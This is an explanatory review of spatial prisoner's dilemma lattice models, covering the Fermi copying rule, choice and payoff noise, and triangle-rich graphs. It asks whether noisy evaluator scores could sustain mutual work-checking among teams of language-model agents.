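# Does noisy payoff evaluation sustain cooperation among networked AI agents? Spatial prisoner's dilemma models and the evidence from language-model agents

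## The prediction and the ideas behind it

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of mathematical models of cooperation between neighbours. Each player holds a fixed place in a network, plays a simple game with its neighbours, and occasionally copies the behaviour of one who earned more. Biologists and physicists have studied these models since the early 1990s. One surprising result is that, on some networks, a moderate amount of random error, or noise, in the payoffs or in the copying sustains cooperation that would die out if players copied better earners accurately.

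Teams of AI agents can have the same layout. Suppose an operator runs 400 agents on a long software project, and each agent exchanges messages with the same four others throughout. Each agent can either spend effort checking its neighbours' work or accept their checks and offer none. An automatic evaluator scores every agent but makes mistakes, and a low-scoring agent may copy what a better-scoring neighbour does. The lattice models imply that the evaluator's mistakes can help the agents keep helping each other, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

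The agents here are language-model agents. A language model is a program that reads text and continues it, drawing each next word (or piece of a word) from probabilities it computes. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, some record of earlier events and a means of acting, such as sending messages or choosing a move in a game.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs, ordered T > R > P > S, define the game.

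| Player's move | Partner's move | Player's payoff | Weak version | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R (reward) | 1 | benefit − cost |
| Cooperate | Defect | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | −cost |
| Defect | Cooperate | T (temptation) | b | benefit |
| Defect | Defect | P (punishment) | 0 | 0 |

Defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does, since T > R and P > S. But if both players defect, each gets P, which is less than the R each would get if both cooperated.

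The donation game is the easiest version to picture. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) build the payoffs from a single act of help, which lowers the helper's payoff and raises the partner's by more. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 3, then R = 2, T = 3, S = −1 and P = 0.

Most lattice studies use the weak version, so called because a player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects. The only payoff that varies is the temptation b, which a defector gets against a cooperator when mutual cooperation gives each player 1. (Papers on the donation game often use b for the benefit, which is a different quantity.) The tie at 0 seems to matter little on a lattice, since Szabó and Fáth report in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that the spatial game has the same qualitative properties when S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is slightly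 below zero.

### Why cooperators need a network

Players in the evolutionary version do not reason. Each one either always cooperates or always defects. It adds up its payoffs, compares the total with another player's, and may copy that player's strategy. Because players can only copy strategies that someone still uses, cooperation cannot return once no cooperators are left.

In a well-mixed population, players draw their partners at random. Let ρ be the share of cooperators. In an average round of the donation game, a cooperator earns ρ × benefit − cost, and a defector earns ρ × benefit. A defector therefore earns more than a cooperator by exactly the cost, at every value of ρ. Copying then turns cooperators into defectors until none remain, and the average payoff falls to zero.

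Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that fixed neighbours change this outcome. In their model, as Szabó and Fáth describe it, players sit on a square grid and play the weak dilemma with the eight players around them. (Nowak and May often had each player also play against itself, which favours cooperators; the numbers here exclude that game.) Then all players simultaneously update their strategies, each copying whoever earned the most among itself and its neighbours. Only the starting pattern is random.

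Defection is held back because defectors earn nothing from each other. With b = 1.1, a single defector in a grid of cooperators earns 8 × 1.1 = 8.8, more than any cooperator, so its eight neighbours copy it. In the resulting 3 × 3 block, a defector at a corner earns 5.5, one in the middle of a side earns 3.3, and the one in the centre earns nothing. Every defector on the rim touches a cooperator who earns 6 or more, so all eight switch back, leaving a single defector, and the cycle repeats.

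Cooperators can also gain ground. Along a straight border, each cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3b. The border moves in the cooperators' favour as long as b is below 5/3. This mechanism is called network reciprocity. Cooperators survive because the fixed network lets them cluster and mostly meet each other. If the starting pattern contains few cooperators, the compact groups they need are rare, and the result depends heavily on where the cooperators happen to be.

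Cooperation can survive without noise in Nowak and May's model. The noise result comes from a different updating rule, in which players revise their strategies one at a time and partly at random. This rule makes the borders between clusters ragged, which favours defectors, so cooperators survive only when the temptation to defect is much lower. In this harsher setting, the amount of noise starts to affect cooperation.

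### The Fermi rule

In 1998 Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, studied a lattice where a randomly chosen player x looks at one random neighbour y and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp((Ux − Uy) / K)),

where Ux and Uy are the two total payoffs. Physicists call this the Fermi rule, after a function of the same shape in statistical physics. K is the choice noise, and Szabó and Tőke introduced it to permit "irrational choices". Near K = 0 a player always copies a better earner and never a worse one. At very large K it tosses a coin.

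On a grid where each player has four neighbours and b = 1.05, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.15, while a neighbouring cooperator that also has three cooperating neighbours earns 3. Because the defector earns more, it never copies the cooperator when K is near 0. It does so with probability 0.18 at K = 0.1 and 0.38 at K = 0.32.

If the defector instead has only two cooperating neighbours, it earns 2.10 against the cooperator's 3. It copies the cooperator almost every time at K = 0.1, and still with probability 0.94 at K = 0.32. A K of 0.32 therefore weakens the effect of the better-placed defector's small lead but mostly preserves the effect of a well-supported cooperator's large lead. At K = 10 both probabilities are close to one half, so even the cooperator's large lead has almost no effect. This arithmetic suggests why a middling K might favour cooperators, but it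 covers only one pair of players, and only simulation can show what happens on a whole lattice.

Some papers use the intensity of selection, which is the inverse of K. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco call K a temperature of selection. Very high values of K produce random drift, and very low values produce strict imitation of better earners.

Could noise save cooperators without a network? Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, give the equation for a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule:

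dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh((UD − UC) / 2K),

where UD and UC are the average payoffs of defectors and cooperators. Since UD is always the larger, the right-hand side is negative at every K, and ρ falls to zero. Noise only slows the fall. With four partners each, b = 1.05 and half the population cooperating, raising K from 0.1 to 0.32 makes the decline about three times slower.

The answer changes if players do not copy each other. Szabó and Fáth also treat a rule under which each player compares what its own two moves would earn against its current partners, and picks the better one less reliably as K grows. Under this rule, in a well-mixed population with no network, cooperation rises steadily from zero towards one half as K grows, without a peak. It rises because players make more mistakes, and when a player's best move is to defect, every mistake is an act of cooperation. A rise in cooperation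 among noisier agents is therefore weak evidence for the lattice effect, especially if cooperation stays below one half.

### Five things that go by the name of noise

| Kind | What varies at random | Example in the agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise (K) | Whether a player copies a neighbour, given both payoffs | An agent reads that its neighbour scored higher and keeps its old habits |
| Payoff noise | The payoff that a player receives or compares | The evaluator gives good work a low score |
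| Action error | The move that a player carries out | An agent tries to send a check and the tool call fails |
| Observation error | A player's view of another's move | An agent takes a late check for a missing one |
| Sampling temperature | The words a model draws from its computed probabilities | The same prompt leads to "cooperate" on one run and "defect" on the next |

Lattice studies often use K to represent several of these at once. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009) lists payoff fluctuations, errors of decision or perception, emotions and free will among the things K may stand for. Hauert and Szabó name variation in payoffs and mistakes in decision making.

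For payoff noise, this folding is exact under restrictive assumptions. Suppose a player copies a neighbour whenever the neighbour appears to earn more, but each of the two totals it compares carries a fresh, independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of scale K. The Fermi rule then gives the exact probability of copying. A K of 0.32 corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 0.41 on each total, where totals for cooperators run from 0 to 4. An evaluator that makes new, unrelated mistakes at every comparison therefore works much like choice noise, but one that always overrates the same agents does not, because those agents' neighbours will keep copying them whatever they do.

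Random variation in who meets whom can have a similar effect. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes work by Traulsen and others in which individuals have a random number of interactions, so two players with the same strategy can earn different payoffs. This variation in payoffs weakens selection, or equivalently raises the effective K.

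Other modellers treat the kinds of noise separately. Tanimoto (2016), in *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect*, has one model with action errors and another in which players consult a payoff table with random noise added. *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas* (2013) adds noise to the measurement of fitness, which is the closest match to an evaluator that misjudges payoffs, and reports more cooperation on square and triangular lattices.

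Sampling temperature is easily confused with K because the formula is the same. A language model divides its internal scores for possible next words by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so its choice between two words follows a Fermi curve. But the scores measure how well each word continues the text, and they need not depend on what a neighbour earned. Raising the temperature also does not necessarily change behaviour much. If a model choosing between two words gives "defect" a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, it still gives it about 0.97 at temperature 2.

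### The prediction

The claim is that when players copy by the Fermi rule on some fixed networks, for a range of temptations just above b = 1, cooperators die out when K is very small, survive when K is moderate, and die out again when K is large. On the square lattice with four neighbours and b = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth put the limits of survival at K = 0.084 and K = 1.151, with the highest share of cooperators between them. In the version for payoff noise, the size of the error in the payoffs replaces K, and the predicted curve has the same shape.

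The prediction holds only on some networks. On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators withstand the most temptation when there is no noise, and that adding noise only hurts them. Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, found that cooperation can be highest at medium noise, at zero noise, or in both regions, depending on the neighbourhood and on who copies whom. An operator who wants to apply the prediction therefore has to know whether the communication graph has many triangles.

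Cooperation also survives only within a small range of temptations. Cooperators die out above a critical temptation, and Szolnoki and colleagues found that on the square lattice this is at most 1.078 for any K. A defector can therefore earn only about 8 per cent more from a cooperator than each player earns from mutual cooperation. In the donation game on the same lattice, at K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó's threshold implies that the benefit must be more than 48 times the cost for cooperation to survive. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments are far outside this range. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, they give a temptation of 2 and a sucker's payoff of −0.5. The square-lattice model predicts no cooperation with these payoffs at any noise level, so an experiment that uses them and finds no noise peak does not contradict the model.

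Population size is another difficulty. Szabó and colleagues ran lattices of 400 × 400 to 2000 × 2000 players, whereas a team of 400 agents fills only a 20 × 20 grid. Szolnoki and colleagues warn that in small systems one strategy soon takes over, even where both would survive in a large one. A small team could therefore lose all its cooperators by chance, even at a noise level that should favour cooperation in theory.

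If the lattice mechanism is at work among agents, cooperation should rise and then fall as noise increases on the fixed graph, and this peak should disappear when the same agents get new random partners every round. Both predictions depend on payoff-based copying, which the models assume. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) point out in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that this kind of imitation did not emerge in experiments with people. It is an open question whether language-model agents copy better-scoring neighbours unless the system is designed to make them do so.

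## Lattice simulations with noise in copying

Players in the lattice simulations copy better earners because the program makes them do it. The remaining questions are how much noise in the copying helps cooperators, on which graphs, and by what mechanism. Most of the answers come from György Szabó and his co-workers, who ran much the same program on a series of graphs between 1998 and 2009.

### The algorithm

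Szabó and Tőke introduced the procedure, and Szabó and colleagues used it in 2005 with one change to the payoffs. It goes like this:

1. Put one player on every site of a square lattice, and join opposite edges so that nobody sits at a border. Make each player a cooperator or a defector at random.
2. Pick a player x at random, then pick one of its four neighbours, y, at random.
3. Add up what x earns from the games with all four of its neighbours. Do the same for y.
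4. Let x copy y's strategy with the probability that the Fermi rule gives.
5. Go back to step 2.

A pick changes nothing when x and y use the same strategy, so strategies change only along the borders between cooperators and defectors. On a lattice of N players, N picks make one Monte Carlo step, which gives each player an average of one chance to change strategy. The program runs until the share of cooperators stops drifting, then averages it over many more steps. Unlike in Nowak and May's model, the final share does not depend on the starting pattern.

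Wu and Holme ran their simulations for 20,000 steps and averaged over the last 3,000. Szolnoki and colleagues let lattices of 100,000 to a million players settle for at least 500,000 steps before measuring. The published curves therefore describe the state reached after long runs. A team of agents that revises its strategies a few dozen times may still be far from that state, especially near the critical temptation, where settling takes longest.

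### The peak on the square lattice

At any fixed K, the share of cooperators falls as the temptation b rises, and it reaches zero at the critical temptation. Szabó and colleagues measured the critical temptation at many values of K and published the results as a curve. The curve starts at 1 when K is near 0, peaks at about K = 0.32, and falls back towards 1 as K grows without limit. Later measurements by Szabó and Fáth and by Szolnoki and colleagues give values for several points on the curve.

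| Choice noise K | Critical temptation b |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 |
| 0.084 | 1.03 |
| about 0.32 (peak) | 1.078 |
| 0.4 | 1.073 |
| 1.151 | 1.03 |
| very large | 1 |

Cooperators survive over a wide range of K but a very narrow range of b. At b = 1.03, the highest K at which they survive is almost 14 times the lowest, but at every K they die out once b exceeds about 1.08.

If an evaluator gives 100 points to a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, the best K is 8 points, and the window for the temptation is also about 8 points wide. Few designers of agent teams will know their payoffs to within a few per cent, so even a team that meets all the other assumptions could easily fall outside the window.

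When b is just below 1, the effect reverses, and a moderate amount of noise hurts cooperation instead of helping it. A defector then earns slightly less from a cooperator than cooperators earn from each other, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. For b between 0.94 and 1, Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators take over the whole lattice when K is very small or very large, but some defectors survive when K is moderate.

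Szabó and colleagues also found the peak with an approximate calculation, so it does not seem to be an artefact of the simulations. They calculated the critical temptation by tracking the probability of every arrangement of cooperators and defectors on a small block of players. Pairs of players are too small a block to reproduce the peak. They give a critical temptation of 2 when K is near 0, whereas the simulations give 1. Blocks of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 players do reproduce it, and at K = 0.4 the 3 × 3 block gives a critical temptation of 1.066, against 1.073 in the simulations. The peak therefore depends on how several neighbours are arranged together.

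Wu and Holme measured the share of cooperators instead of the critical temptation, and found that it peaked at about K = 0.3 for both b = 1.02 and b = 1.045. They also caution that when K is infinite, copying occurs with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs, so cooperators make up half the population on average, as they did at the start. An experiment with very noisy agents could therefore record a lot of cooperation only because the noise removed all selection, or because the run was too short for defectors to win.

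Some modellers still fix K at a single value. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026), for example, sets K = 0.1 on random networks of 1,000 players. On the square lattice, that value lies well to the left of the peak. Szabó and Fáth show that cooperators at K = 0.1 are close to extinction when b = 1.036. At K = 0.32, cooperators can withstand a temptation about twice as far above 1.

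### Why moderate noise helps

Wu and Holme base their explanation on payoffs at the border between cooperators and defectors. Cooperators there earn more on average than the defectors they face, but the highest earner is always a defector with three cooperating neighbours. When K is near 0, neighbours copy this defector whenever they compare payoffs with it, so defection spreads from the best-placed defectors. Moderate noise weakens the effect of such a defector's small payoff lead more than it weakens the effect of the larger leads held by well-supported cooperators.

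A small example shows the effect in numbers. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose, not a result from the literature. Cooperators (C) fill the lower part of a square lattice and defectors (D) the upper part. On top of the flat front lies an extra row of cooperators that stops partway along. With b = 1.05, the players near the end of that row earn:

```
D 1.05    D 1.05    D 1.05    D 0       D 0
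C 3       C 3       C 2       D 2.10    D 1.05
C 4       C 4       C 4       C 3       C 3
```

The extra row grows if the defector at its end, who earns 2.10, becomes a cooperator, and shrinks if the cooperator at its end, who earns 2, becomes a defector. When the program picks the end defector, that defector has a one in four chance of looking at the end cooperator and the same chance of looking at the cooperator below, who earns 3. The end cooperator, when picked, may likewise look at the end defector or at the defector above, who earns 1.05.

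The row's net chance of growing per pick is the chance that the end defector switches when picked, minus the chance that the end cooperator switches when picked. Part of this difference comes from the two end players comparing themselves with each other, and the rest comes from their comparisons with their other neighbours.

| K | From the two ends comparing with each other | From comparisons with other neighbours | Net chance of growing |
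|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | +0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.32 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.18 |
| 2 | −0.01 | +0.06 | 0.05 |

When K is near 0, only the sign of a payoff difference matters. The end defector's lead of 0.10 over the end cooperator has as much effect as the 0.90 lead of the cooperator below, and the row does not advance on average. Raising K to 0.32 removes most of the effect of the small lead but little of the effect of the large ones. At K = 2, the large leads also lose most of their effect.

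In this example, growth is fastest at about K = 0.26, close to the peak at 0.32. The example is not a derivation of the peak, because it leaves out most of what happens along a front.

On a perfectly flat front, cooperators earn 3 and the defectors facing them earn 1.05, so defectors can hardly ever get in. But according to EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, cooperators advance unevenly, and defectors invade through the resulting irregularities in the front.

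The same arithmetic applies to the gap left when two partial rows grow towards each other until one defector separates them. That defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.15, more than any of its neighbours, so it never switches when K is near 0. Its chance of switching each time it is picked is about 0.05 at K = 0.1 and 0.11 at K = 0.32. Even then the gap is more likely to widen than to close, which may partly explain why cooperators can withstand so little temptation on this lattice.

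The example also helps explain a puzzling early result. In 1998, Szabó and Tőke reported much higher critical temptations, 1.85 at K = 0.1 and 1.66 at K = 0.5, so cooperators did worse in the noisier of the two settings. But in their version each player also played against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra point and every defector nothing. The end cooperator then earns 3 instead of 2, which is more than the end defector earns. The row's net chance of growing is 0.5 when K is near 0, and noise can only reduce it.

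Their thresholds therefore cannot be compared with those from 2005. They also suggest that the prediction for AI agents may not hold if checking a neighbour's work also improves the checker's own score, because the defector may then have no small lead for noise to weaken.

### Triangles

No two neighbours of a player on the square lattice are neighbours of each other, so the lattice contains no triangles. Szabó and colleagues compared it with two other lattices on which each player also has four neighbours. *Cooperation in the noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006) added two random graphs, again with four neighbours per player. One has random links, so triangles are very rare. The other consists of triangles joined at their corners in a random pattern.

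| Graph | Triangles | Critical temptation, K near 0 | Effect of raising K on the critical temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | None | 1 | Rises to a peak near K = 0.32, then falls |
| Lattice of four-player cliques | Many, but in separate cliques | 1 | Almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Random graph | Almost none | 1 | Rises to a peak near K = 0.37, then falls |
| Kagome lattice | Joined across the whole graph | 3/2 | Only falls |
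| Random graph of triangles | Joined across the whole graph | About 3/2 | Only falls |

In the lattice of cliques, players form groups of four who are all neighbours of one another, and each player has one link outside the group. Half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other, compared with a third on the kagome lattice. The lattice of cliques has more triangles by this measure, yet it behaves like the square lattice, which has none. The outcome therefore depends on whether the triangles in the communication graph overlap in a chain that spans it, which an operator cannot determine by counting them.

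Szabó and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, with preliminary support from other lattices. The triangular lattice and the square lattice with diagonal links behave like the kagome lattice, while the cubic and honeycomb lattices behave like the square one. They also found an exception in a line of players, each linked to the two nearest on each side. The line is full of overlapping triangles, but cooperators do not survive on it when K is near 0.

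Vukov and colleagues explain step by step why joined triangles help. Begin with a single triangle of cooperators among defectors, with b = 1.05 and K near 0:

1. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. Each defector next to them earns 1.05, and all other defectors earn 0.
2. A defector copies the cooperator it touches. The new cooperator earns only 1 and will probably switch back soon.
3. Meanwhile the cooperator it copied earns 3. The remaining defector in that triangle now touches two cooperators and earns 2.10, so it is likely to copy the one with 3.
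4. If it does so in time, the three players form a new triangle of cooperators, and the process can start again from its free corners.

Step 3 works only if 2b is less than 3, so b must be below 3/2. None of the steps needs noise. Growth stops at a defector that separates two branches, because that defector earns from cooperators on both sides. Since every triangle can start a branch, the branches soon block each other, and the final share of cooperators reflects a balance between spreading and blocking. Noise upsets this balance by breaking up triplets that would otherwise be stable.

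That account fits the critical temptation, but it doesn't fully explain the share of cooperators. On the kagome lattice at very low noise (K = 0.01), Wu and Holme found that cooperation survives over a wide range of temptations up to 1.5, but the share of cooperators stays at only about a quarter. These cooperators form isolated groups of five.

Szolnoki and colleagues then mapped the share over the whole range of b and K. For b below about 1.18, the highest share on the kagome lattice occurs at a positive K, with a second, lower peak close to K = 0. The peak at positive K disappears at higher values of b.

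On graphs where triangles join up, noise always lowers the highest temptation that cooperators can withstand, but it does not always reduce their number. At low temptations, a moderate amount of noise increases the number of cooperators, and it does so over a range of temptations wider than the whole window on the square lattice. An experiment on such a graph could therefore also find that cooperation peaks at moderate noise. Cooperation would persist at very low noise, whereas on the square lattice it dies out.

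Loops, which are closed paths of links, also affect cooperation, and a lattice has many short ones. Vukov and colleagues found that cooperators withstand more temptation on random graphs than on the lattices they resemble locally, because a growing group of cooperators is less likely to run into its own branches. Of the graphs they compared, cooperators withstand the most temptation on the random graph of triangles when K is low, and on the random graph without triangles when K is above about 0.4.

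Hauert and Szabó had found that random links helped cooperators at K = 0.1. They had expected the opposite, because long-range links weaken local clusters. Apparently cooperators need lasting neighbours more than spatially close ones. This is convenient for a team of agents, because an operator can assign each agent four permanent partners at random.

### What noise does to clusters

In the simulations, noise does something like breaking up clusters of defectors, but only at temptations outside the range where the noise peak occurs, so this does not describe the peak.

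Szabó and Tőke describe small "gangs" of defectors wandering among cooperators at b = 1.222 and K = 0.1, in their version with self-play. A lone defector earns 4.89 while each of its four neighbours earns 4, so one of them copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperators to exploit and earns 3.67. The cooperators beside them earn 4, and before long one of the two defectors becomes a cooperator, which leaves the gang either where it was or one site away.

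Gangs that collide can merge. Sometimes a player copies another who earned less, and this can split a gang or remove it. At K = 0.5, the process removes all defectors from the lattice for temptations up to 1.27. In Nowak and May's model, which has no such noise, isolated gangs can stay in place forever.

Without self-play, the mechanism fails. At b = 1.05, two adjacent defectors earn 3.15 each while the cooperators beside them earn 3, so the pair tends to grow. It tends to shrink only if b is below 1. Szabó and Fáth accordingly find that at K = 0.4 cooperators take over the whole lattice only when b is below 0.952, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

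Between b = 1 and the critical temptation, defectors never disappear. Near the critical temptation they fill most of the lattice, leaving cooperators in scattered groups. Hauert and Szabó describe these groups drifting at random, splitting, merging and sometimes vanishing. The cooperators survive much like an infection, which lasts only while it reaches new hosts faster than the old ones recover.

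On the square lattice, cooperation disappears abruptly as the temptation to defect approaches its critical value. The share of cooperators is roughly proportional to the distance below that value raised to the power 0.58. Raising the temptation from 0.010 to 0.005 below the critical value therefore removes about a third of the cooperators, and raising it by another 0.005 removes the rest.

Noise also damages groups of cooperators directly, breaking their triplets on graphs of triangles, as described above. *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports a similar effect on a square lattice under a different copying rule, in which a player's neighbours compete to replace its strategy. More noise fragmented the clusters of cooperators and wiped out the small ones. In this model, noise helped cooperation only when payoffs also depended on players'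 accumulated wealth.

Noise makes copying less faithful to payoffs, which hurts players who depend on being copied reliably. On the square lattice with K near 0, these are defectors with three cooperating neighbours, whose payoff lead is small. Noise weakens the advantage this lead gives them, so groups of cooperators can spread at their edges faster than noise destroys them. Where triangles in the network join up, cooperators can already spread without noise, so noise helps them less and can break up their stable triplets.

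Besides looking for a peak, one can check for the mechanism in a team of agents by tracking which agents are imitated as noise rises. If the mechanism is at work, defectors with small leads should lose influence, while cooperators with large leads should keep attracting imitators.

### When players also copy the noise level

In the simulations described so far, the experimenter set K. Szolnoki and colleagues let it evolve by giving each player its own K. Whenever a player compared itself with a neighbour, separate random draws decided whether it copied the neighbour's strategy and whether it copied the neighbour's K. On a square lattice with b = 1.05 and five starting values of K, one value had replaced all the others after about 1,000 steps. The surviving K was always close to, but slightly below, the value that gives the most cooperation when everyone shares the same K.

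On the kagome lattice, the final noise level depends on the starting values. At b = 1.1, populations whose values all start below 0.038 drift towards zero noise, and those that start above it settle at about 0.21. Populations whose starting values cover the whole range in which cooperators can survive also settle at about 0.21.

So nobody has to tune the noise in this model, but selection works only while cooperators and defectors are both present. In one run at b = 1.05, all the starting noise levels lay outside the range in which cooperators survive. The cooperators were gone after 2,600 steps. Everyone then earned the same payoff, so the noise levels spread by chance alone.

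## Lattice simulations with noise in payoffs

Some lattice models add noise to the payoffs that players compare, which is where an automatic evaluator would make its mistakes, and keep the choice noise K fixed. Errors of the same size for everyone have much the same effect as a higher K. But in simulations, errors that grow with the payoff have helped cooperators at temptation values where no amount of choice noise can sustain cooperation.

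### A peak from noisy payoffs

In *Coherence resonance in a spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Matjaž Perc (2006) used a square lattice with four neighbours per player. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + r and the cooperator earns −r. Perc fixed K at 0.1 and added a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with standard deviation σ to the payoffs at each interaction.

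Without errors, cooperators die out once r exceeds 0.00634. Perc set r at 0.0065, just above that limit, and varied σ. Cooperators made up 9.1 per cent of the population at σ = 0.01, 61.9 per cent at σ = 0.20 and 14.8 per cent at σ = 0.72.

The temptation to defect in this experiment is tiny. The payoffs form a donation game in which r is the cost of helping divided by the benefit minus the cost. At r = 0.0065, the benefit is about 155 times the cost. For example, an agent that spends one minute checking a neighbour's work would have to save that neighbour more than two and a half hours. The best error is about 31 times the extra 0.0065 that a defector gets from a cooperator, but only a fifth of the reward for mutual cooperation.

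### Why payoff noise acts like a higher K

Szabó and Fáth remark that Perc's curves look very similar to their own curve for choice noise. Payoff errors match the Fermi rule exactly only if they follow a Gumbel distribution, but Gaussian errors come close. To see this, suppose player x compares itself with a neighbour y whose true total payoff is higher by D.

1. Each total is the sum of four payoffs, and each payoff has an independent error with variance σ². The difference between the two totals therefore contains eight errors, with a combined variance of 8σ².
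2. The Fermi rule is itself close to a Gaussian error. Imagine a player who adds a Gaussian error with variance 8K²/π to D and copies y whenever the result is positive. Plotted against D, this player's chance of copying has the same slope at D = 0 as the Fermi curve, and nearly the same shape.
3. Variances of independent errors add up, so the total is 8K²/π + 8σ², which equals (8/π)(K² + πσ²).
4. By step 2, a Gaussian error of that size is roughly a Fermi rule with

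K_eff = √(K² + πσ²).

By this formula, Perc's three cases have an effective K of about 0.10, 0.37 and 1.28. Cooperation is highest in the 0.37 case, which is close to 0.32, the value at which cooperators on the square lattice survive the highest temptation to defect. When K is 0.1, the formula gives about 0.17 as the σ most favorable to cooperation.

Published work supports the general idea. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, derived a simple approximation, with correction terms, for how much a random number of interactions weakens selection. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* takes this randomness further, since its players typically compare payoffs from a single interaction. On a lattice, every player meets all its neighbours before each comparison, so this randomness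 is missing and the modeller has to add the errors explicitly.

Perc and Marhl (2006) ran a more direct test in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*. They replaced the lattice with equations that track how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side. With exact payoffs, the share of cooperators peaked at an intermediate K. They then fixed K at 0.001, so that players nearly always copied the better earner, and got the same curves by varying σ.

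This is stronger evidence for the interchange of K and σ than for the peak itself. In these equations cooperators always survive when r is below 1/3, meaning that help need only be worth more than four times its cost. In Perc's simulation without payoff noise, help must be worth about 159 times its cost. Perc and Marhl acknowledge that the pair method cannot distinguish between different lattices and is less accurate near extinction.

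The formula also implies that averaging repeated evaluations removes much of the effect. In Perc's best case, averaging ten independent readings of each payoff before copying would lower the effective K from 0.37 to 0.15.

### Where the approximation is weak

The peak at 0.32 is for the weak dilemma, in which a cooperator facing a defector earns 0. In Perc's game that cooperator loses r. When a defector and a cooperator each have three cooperating neighbours, the defector earns 3(b − 1) more in the weak game and 4r more in Perc's. No fixed factor therefore converts one game's temptation scale to the other's, and the best K may not be exactly the same.

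Hauert and Szabó's threshold for the donation game on the square lattice at K = 0.1 corresponds to an r of about 0.021, more than three times Perc's 0.00634. The payoffs, lattice and stated K are the same, so the two programs probably differ in some other way. If that difference changes the effect of K = 0.1, the close match between 0.37 and 0.32 is partly coincidence.

The distribution of the errors also matters. Szabó and Fáth describe Perc's errors as drawn uniformly from the range between −σ and σ, which would put the best case at an effective K of 0.23. Even with Gaussian errors, the formula is inaccurate for large payoff differences. On a flat front between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator earns almost 2 more than the defector opposite. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.37, a cooperator copies that defector about once in 230 comparisons. In Perc's model at σ = 0.20, this happens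 less than once in 2,000, because large Gaussian errors are rare. Gaussian payoff noise should therefore harm well-supported cooperators less than the equivalent choice noise.

Finally, step 1 assumes that all eight errors are independent. If a single error affects both players in a game equally, the error in the game between x and y cancels out of the comparison. Six errors remain, and the effective K in Perc's best case falls to 0.32. If one error shifts every payoff on the lattice by the same amount, it cancels and K stays at 0.1. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) treats environmental fluctuations, such as changes in nutrients that affect bacterial communities, as substantially different from noise in payoff observations, where each individual gets its own independent error. The formula fits only independent errors, and a real evaluator's errors may be partly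 shared or biased.

### Perc's own explanations

Perc and his co-workers explained the peak in two other ways, one of which is based on the order of the four payoffs. Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions*, point out that T exceeds R and P exceeds S by only r, which is much smaller than the gap of 1 between R and P. A modest error often reverses the two small gaps, which temporarily removes the defector's advantage, but it hardly ever reverses the large one. Big errors can reverse the large gap too, and then two defectors can appear to do better than two cooperators.

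The table works out these chances for a single pair of payoffs with independent errors, at r = 0.0065.

| σ | Share of cooperators (Perc) | Effective K | Chance that R appears to exceed T | Chance that P appears to exceed R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 0.10 | 32% | practically 0 |
| 0.20 | 61.9% | 0.37 | 49% | 0.02% |
| 0.72 | 14.8% | 1.28 | just under 50% | 16% |

The account correctly predicts the rise and the fall, but it can't be the whole explanation. The errors are symmetrical, so they widen the gap between T and R as often as they narrow it, and on average a defector still earns r more. In a well-mixed population, that average decides the outcome. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2016) proved in *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks* that in large populations of imitators whose payoffs fluctuate, strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone earns less, remain stable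 however large the shocks are. Universal defection is a strict equilibrium in Perc's game, since a lone cooperator earns less than 0. If a well-mixed population played this game, the payoffs would change rank as often as they do on a lattice, but a few cooperators could not be expected to spread.

The explanation therefore has to include the lattice. Perc and Szolnoki's main example also supports this. They developed their argument for a model of six competing species on a grid, where equations for a well-mixed population did not reproduce the noise effect but equations for blocks of four neighbouring sites did. The effective-K account already includes the lattice, because it says that moderate noise helps cooperators by weakening well-placed defectors at the edges of clusters.

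The two accounts also have different implications for small errors. At σ = 0.03, R appears to exceed T in 44 per cent of cases, close to the maximum of 50, so the ranking argument implies that most of the benefit should already be present. The effective K is only 0.11, however, which implies that most of the benefit comes at larger σ. A simulation at a larger r, where cooperators need more help, could easily distinguish the two accounts.

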